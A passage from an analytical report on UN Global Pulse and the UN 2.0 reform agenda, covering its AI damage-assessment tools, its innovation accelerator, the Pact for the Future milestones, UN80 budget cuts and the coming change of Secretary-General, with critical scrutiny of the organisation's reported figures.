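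A randomised trial can show which of two letters persuades more people to claim a benefit, but not whether they would have preferred a different benefit. Someone has to come up with the options before anyone can test them, and UN officials in a capital city are not always the best people to do it. Global Pulse has also presented work on combining foresight and behavioural science at *Foresight Meets Behavioural Science*, a UN Innovation Network event for UN staff.

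But this is a reason to do creative work, not to count it as behavioural science. The label matters because an entity that sent its staff to a storytelling workshop could report progress in behavioural science and still have nobody who could design the ILO's letter experiment.

### DISHA

Global Pulse's data work has been tested more clearly than its behavioural science. The lab leads DISHA (Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Action), a partnership that makes AI tools for humanitarian organisations. It developed DISHA's damage assessment tool with Google Research and UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, which maps destroyed buildings after earthquakes, floods and storms.

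UNOSAT's analysts used to study high-resolution satellite images by eye, which often took 10 to 14 days for a large disaster. With the new tool, a Google Research model called Open Buildings outlines each building in the image, and the software then flags those that look damaged. Analysts check and correct the results and add context before UNOSAT publishes anything.

In 2024, the partners tried this on data from nine recent disasters. UN Global Pulse reports that it cut the time needed for a first assessment to one-sixth and let analysts cover seven times the area. This is a far better kind of evidence than a workshop survey because it compares two ways of doing the same task. However, the partners ran the test themselves, and the measured time doesn't include the wait for suitable images, which after a hurricane can last until the clouds clear.

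UNOSAT then used the tool in six live disasters in 2025. After Hurricane Melissa, it was about 80 percent accurate, and UNOSAT released the results through its normal channels. In other cases the tool mainly provided building outlines, sometimes because the images or the pattern of damage didn't allow a full assessment. UN Global Pulse reports that the outlines alone saved analysts weeks of work. So far, 71 percent of UNOSAT's analysts have trained on the system.

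Global Pulse doesn't explain its accuracy figure fully enough. If a storm damages one building in ten, software that marks every building as intact will be 90 percent accurate without finding any of the damaged ones. Relief workers need to know how many damaged buildings the tool misses and how many of its warnings are false. DISHA plans to publish performance benchmarks, which should help.

Global Pulse also overstates the speed result. It writes in the introduction to its 2025 report that the tool helps responders "identify urgent needs up to six times faster", but the test measured how quickly analysts produced a damage map. A family's need for food or medicine depends on much more than damage to its home, and aid can still be delayed after the map is ready.

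DISHA's other main tool, developed with the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates where people have gone after a disaster in the Philippines. It uses anonymised phone activity from the operator Globe Telecom, whose data cover about half of the country's mobile users. The software flags a likely movement of people when an area has unusually many or few active phones, and combines this with estimates of local poverty. Three UN entities and the charity Catholic Relief Services used the tool during at least six disasters in 2025. A low count could also mean that a storm knocked out a phone mast, so users have to check it against other information. Global Pulse gives no example of an aid delivery that changed because of the tool.

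### The Global Pulse Accelerator Programme

The Accelerator Programme is the lab's main innovation project. It grew out of a 2023 Global Pulse study that found inflexible funding and a lack of expertise among the reasons so many UN pilots never spread. Each team attends a five-day workshop and writes a plan for expanding its innovation. The most promising teams then receive a grant and mentoring.

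Global Pulse received 384 applications across three cohorts in 2024 and 2025 and accepted 22 teams, or about one in seventeen. Eight innovations shared $480,000 in grants, an average of $60,000 each.

The number of organisations involved is less certain. In the introduction to its 2025 report, UN Global Pulse says the 22 teams came from more than 25 UN organisations, but it later names 12 entities that it supported. The higher figure seems to be a mix-up, because elsewhere the report gives it as the number of organisations that applied to the third cohort.

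Some of the teams have expanded their work. The World Health Organization's Tobacco-Free Farms project reached about 15,000 farmers in Kenya, and 9,927 of them moved to other crops or livelihoods. DrugDash, a UN Population Fund app that helps women and girls in Uganda get contraception, reaches about 146,000 people. SheCan, a World Food Programme scheme for women's financial inclusion, spread to Bolivia and Ecuador.

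Global Pulse estimates the total at 4,325,282 direct beneficiaries, including refugees, students and UN staff. That figure is suspiciously exact for an estimate. The two projects with published head counts account for only about 161,000 people, less than 4 percent of the total.

It is also unclear how many of these people benefited *because of* the programme. Every team joined with an innovation that already worked on some scale, and usually with a large agency behind it. The grants come to about 11 cents per beneficiary, so other money must have paid for nearly all of the services. Global Pulse is more careful about the farming app Farm2Go, saying that the programme enabled its expansion into Latin America "in part", which is probably the right description for most of the other cases too.

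UN Global Pulse reports that 84.2 percent of respondents in the training's second cohort rated the workshops highly effective, and 89.5 percent reported a significant boost to their knowledge. Those percentages would fit 16 and 17 people out of 19, so the survey may be too small to justify the decimal points.

Global Pulse could get a much better answer from its own records. It could check how many innovations grew anyway among applicants who narrowly missed a place. It could also compare the five teams from 2024 that won grants with the nine that attended the workshop without winning one. The groups are small and the winners were presumably already stronger, but a rough comparison would show whether $60,000 and some mentoring make a visible difference.

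The programme may also do more for behavioural science than the storytelling workshops. One of the eight teams in the third cohort, Behavioural Insights in Africa, wants to expand the use of behavioural science in health across the region. It attended the workshop but was not among the three teams that won grants.

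## What did the 2024 Summit of the Future and the UN80 reform change?

The Summit of the Future, held in New York in September 2024, gave UN 2.0 the backing of Member States and led to its first public targets, but it brought no new money. Guterres launched the UN80 reform six months later. It has since become the UN's main programme of change and concentrates on savings, shared services, technology and data. Global Pulse has adapted to both, but the published plans don't give it a formal role in either.

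### How the five skills got into the Pact

In his 2023 policy brief, Guterres treated UN 2.0 as an internal matter that he could handle on his own authority, but the brief seems to have reached the negotiators of the Pact for the Future anyway. Member States worked on the pact from November 2023 to September 2024, according to *Pact for the Future From Adoption to Implementation*, an article from IISD, a research institute that follows UN talks. During that process, the Secretariat offered proposals in eleven policy briefs, including the one on UN 2.0, according to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024).

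The Pact has 56 commitments, called actions. In Action 45(a), Member States agree to make the UN more agile, responsive and resilient, in particular by improving its capabilities in innovation, data analytics, digital transformation, strategic foresight and behavioural science. The wording appears on the UN's progress-tracking page, *Action 45(a)*. The five capabilities match Guterres's quintet almost exactly, but the text doesn't use the name UN 2.0 or mention Global Pulse.

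This is still a gain for the programme because the General Assembly adopted the Pact as a resolution. A new Secretary-General can drop a predecessor's initiative but can't revoke an Assembly resolution.

Guterres's 2025 budget request for carrying out the Pact included no money for the five skills. He asked for $5,183,600, two thirds of it for political work such as mediation and the rest for economic affairs, trade, disarmament, meetings and office space. He asked for another $3.3 million for the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that Member States adopted with the Pact. The budget committee recommended against 13 of the 20 new specialist posts he wanted for political work.

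### The targets for 2026

Guterres's policy brief included a road map but set no targets. The follow-up to the Pact for the Future partly fixes this by setting six public milestones for Action 45(a), which the Secretary-General's office leads.

| Milestone | Deadline | Status on the UN's page |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline assessment | 31 December 2024 | Completed |
| UN 2.0 Week | 13 June 2025 | Completed |
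| 100% of strategic plans and 35% of programme plans include UN 2.0 priorities | 31 December 2026 | In progress |
| 70% of senior leaders have innovation, data and digital objectives; 75% complete new leadership training; 50% of staff have learning goals in innovation, data or digital skills | 31 December 2026 | In progress |
| 15% of new hires are specialists in the five fields; 55% of new job profiles include basic data or digital skills; 60% of entities reach high maturity on UN 2.0 scorecards | 31 December 2026 | In progress |
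| Joint centres of excellence and shared digital infrastructure | 31 December 2026 | In progress |

These targets are much better than none, but they favour the skills that were already strongest. The goals for leaders and for staff learning leave out foresight and behavioural science, the two weakest fields in 2023. The target for new hires covers all five fields together, so an entity could meet it by recruiting only data engineers.

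That target also works badly when the UN is shrinking, because it ignores departures. An entity that hired 20 people, including three data engineers, would reach 15 percent even if ten data engineers left that year.

The two completed milestones provide little evidence of whether skills have improved. For the baseline assessment, over 270 chief executives and experts gave information on more than 100 features of their organisations, and the UN's senior managers saw the results on 5 December 2024. The public page doesn't include the scores, so outsiders can't use them to measure progress. UN 2.0 Week in June 2025 attracted over 16,000 participants, but many of them may have been among the more than 15,000 staff who already belonged to networks on the five skills in 2023.

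The United Nations gives no targets or costs for the UN 2.0 Action Plan on its UN 2.0 website, so the Pact's milestones are the more useful test for now.

The UN Innovation Network's *Grand Opening* (2026) describes the opening session of UN 2.0 Week 2026 as a candid conversation about where UN 2.0 is delivering change and "where progress is uneven". The speakers included Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed and the Resident Coordinator in Mexico, whose team had used foresight in its country plan. The notice doesn't identify the lagging areas.

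Only 14 percent of UN organisations rate their digital maturity as high or very high, according to Guterres's progress report on UN80, the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2026). That would be four organisations if the figure comes from the 28 in the UN's latest technology survey. In 2023, about 40 percent of entities thought they could give Member States the best digital support, but the questions differ, so this isn't evidence of a decline. Still, digital work was one of the stronger fields, and the 14 percent figure makes the goal of high maturity in 60 percent of entities by the end of 2026 look very ambitious.

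Only 30 percent of UN entities have a framework that connects their results and resources and shows how contributions lead to impact. Such frameworks fall under performance and results, the element that Guterres dropped from the quintet after 2021.

### Global Pulse at the Summit

UN Global Pulse presented two projects at the Action Days, the public events that led up to the leaders' meeting. One event was about DISHA, and that week Global Pulse announced its work with Google Research and UNOSAT on damage assessment. The other event, with the UN's Development Coordination Office and the University of New South Wales, was about sea level rise.

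The sea level project is a partnership with Indonesia's planning and foreign ministries. Global Pulse and the planning ministry built a tool that combines climate data, satellite images and social and economic figures to find the coasts most at risk. The tool runs on government servers, and the Water Resources Directorate has used it to assess risky areas, though Global Pulse says adoption is at an early stage. Global Pulse also says the project has "potentially protected" 60 to 75 million people. This figure is probably an estimate of how many people face the risk, since the tool can only protect people if the government acts on its findings. According to Global Pulse, the project brought together 19 ministries and agencies in 2025 to work on a national policy.

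Global Pulse says it was "actively engaged in the Action Days", where it presented projects, but it doesn't claim to have negotiated the Pact.

Global Pulse has an indirect link to the summit's follow-up. On its page for Action 45(a), the UN mentions that UN Women is expanding its AI School and Equality Lab. The UN Women team attended Global Pulse's accelerator workshop in 2025 but didn't win a grant.

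### Does UN 2.0 have a mandate?

In May 2025, the UN Committee for Programme and Coordination, where Member States review the organisation's plans, discussed the work of the Chief Executives Board. One delegation said that UN 2.0 "did not have a mandate" and that states had adopted only certain provisions of the Pact by consensus, according to the committee's *Draft report* (2025). The delegation wanted the board to take this into account. The report doesn't name the delegation or record a reply, so it's hard to tell how widely other states share this view.

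Among the other delegations in the committee's debate on UN priorities that month, one noted that the Pact was not binding and asked whether it should have more prominence. Another insisted that the Secretary-General's initiatives must be consistent with intergovernmental bodies' decisions, the UN Committee for Programme and Coordination reports.

The objection about the mandate is right in a narrow sense. In Action 45(a), Member States endorsed five skills but not Guterres's task team, road map or Accelerator. However, Guterres hardly needs a separate mandate to train the Secretariat's own staff. The objection is stronger for agencies with their own governing bodies, and one delegation told the committee that system-wide approaches should apply to them only with those bodies' consent. UN 2.0 largely avoids this problem because it is voluntary.

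One delegation called the redundancy of more than 700 AI initiatives across the UN "concerning", and said that all such work should stay within existing resources and have clear metrics. The UN Chief Executives Board's AI working group has since launched a searchable catalogue of the initiatives, partly to reduce duplication, according to the board's *Annual overview report* (2026). A count of 700 doesn't prove redundancy, because tools for mapping floods and translating speeches do different jobs. The demand for clear metrics is harder to answer, and it also applies to Global Pulse.

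### UN80 and the budget cuts

UN80 began in March 2025, when the UN was already short of money. The Chief Executives Board expected the UN system's revenue to fall by 20 percent between 2024 and 2026. The General Assembly adopted the Secretariat's 2026 budget without a vote on 30 December 2025, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The budget cut the Secretariat's resources by over 9 percent and its posts by 21 percent. Nine of the ten largest UN entities lost staff between 2025 and April 2026, and one lost an estimated 31 percent.

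The UN80 reform has three parts: savings in the Secretariat, a review of the tasks that Member States have given the UN, and changes to the structure of the whole UN system. Its action plan groups over 80 actions into 31 work packages, each led by a named senior official. A task force meets weekly and Guterres chairs a monthly steering committee, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Summary of deliberations* (2025). This is much tighter management than UN 2.0 has had. By May 2026, 39 percent of the packages were being implemented.

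The cuts could help or hinder UN 2.0. Guterres had always planned to pay for the new skills by moving existing posts and money, and a manager who has to reorganise a department anyway may find it easier to replace a clerical post with a data post. But a manager who has just lost a fifth of the team may decide that foresight training can wait. The published figures don't show which is more common.

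UN Global Pulse says that UN80 "consolidates and accelerates" earlier reforms such as UN 2.0, which is true of technology and data but seems too generous for the rest of the quintet. In the body of his May 2026 progress report, Guterres doesn't mention UN 2.0 by name or discuss behavioural science. The Chief Executives Board was supposed to oversee the UN 2.0 Accelerator, but its report on 2025 mentions UN 2.0 only briefly, in a passage about statistics.

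### Shared technology, data and training

UN80's main technology project is the Technology Accelerator Platform, which will develop tools for many UN entities to share. The first tools are for AI-assisted translation and meetings, finding experts across the UN, and digital identity. Less than 10 percent of entities' spending on technology services goes to shared providers, so there is plenty of room for more sharing. Where entities already share cybersecurity services, the cost per user is 80 percent lower.

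Global Pulse says it "contributed expertise to the design" of this platform, which it calls the Technology Accelerator Programme. That may well be true, but it doesn't describe what it contributed, and Guterres doesn't mention the lab in the body of his progress report. At least one of the first tools, the UN Digital ID, originated elsewhere. It was already a flagship programme of the Chief Executives Board's management committee, and the number of participating entities grew from six to twelve in 2025.

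The data project, the UN System Data Commons, is meant to make public UN data searchable in one place. Twenty-six entities had joined by May 2026, and the launch was due by September. UN80 also includes a Humanitarian Data Collaborative, which should help agencies spot needs earlier and target aid more precisely. DISHA has much the same aims, and the two could work well together, but a donor might reasonably ask why the UN needs both.

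Guterres also wants to merge the UN System Staff College into UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute, to create one training centre for UN staff and Member State officials. The management committee has asked to see the formal proposal before the two governing boards do, according to *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management*, a report by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations. Global Pulse's Capability Hub trains staff in the same skills that the new centre would presumably teach, so the merger could bring the lab's courses to far more people or make a separate training team hard to justify. Global Pulse has links to both institutions, since it took part in a Staff College webinar on scaling innovations in 2025 and UNOSAT is part of UNITAR.

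### What changes for Global Pulse and the UN Futures Lab

Guterres proposes no change to Global Pulse or the UN Futures Lab in the body of the progress report, but two other UN80 measures could affect them.

The first is the pilot knowledge hub for strategic foresight. Staff began by mapping the expertise and products the hub would bring together, and the pilot was due to run until September 2026. The United Nations doesn't expect the hubs to need a decision from Member States, so they could change who does what in foresight fairly quickly. People outside the UN have also discussed how foresight could improve the reform itself. SOIF's *The DFG and the UN80 Initiative* describes one discussion in which speakers drew lessons from Singapore and Portugal and warned that reforms risk being conservative.

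The second is a possible merger of UNDP and UNOPS. UNOPS administers the Futures Lab, and both organisations have a vote on the committee that allocates Global Pulse's trust fund. A merger would therefore change how the Lab is administered and probably alter the balance of votes on the committee. The joint assessment of the merger was still unfinished in May 2026.

The Secretariat's budget cuts don't directly reduce Global Pulse's trust fund, which depends on donors. But core contributions to the UN system from the main group of donor countries also fell, by 27 percent between 2024 and 2025. Guterres is looking for ways to make pooled funds more attractive, which would help Global Pulse if it worked. Pooled funds received less than 9 percent of the UN system's revenue in 2025, against a target of 30 percent.

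Global Pulse has adjusted its programmes to the new agenda. For the fourth cohort of its Accelerator Programme, announced in May 2026, it chose teams that could show "alignment with UN80 priorities" as well as results from pilots. It received 185 eligible applications from 45 UN entities and accepted nine teams, or about one in twenty. Demand for this kind of help has continued despite the cuts and may have grown because of them, since a team that loses its budget has more reason to look for a grant.

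### A new Secretary-General

Guterres's ten-year term is ending, and his successor takes office on 1 January 2027, according to the Global Summitry Project's *UN Activities* (2026). The four open milestones for Action 45(a), which Guterres set, are due the day before, so his successor will have to explain any that the UN misses.

Guterres's successor will inherit the Pact's commitment to the five skills but does not have to keep the UN 2.0 name, the task team or the Accelerator, whose planned three years also end in 2026. Guterres accepts that UN80's future is open too, writing that Member States and the next Secretary-General will "decide what comes next".

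Global Pulse is more exposed to the change of Secretary-General than most UN teams, because the Secretary-General's office chairs the committee of its trust fund and makes the final decisions. A successor could turn it into a different kind of lab without asking the General Assembly. But Global Pulse is much older than UN 2.0 and has already survived one change of Secretary-General.
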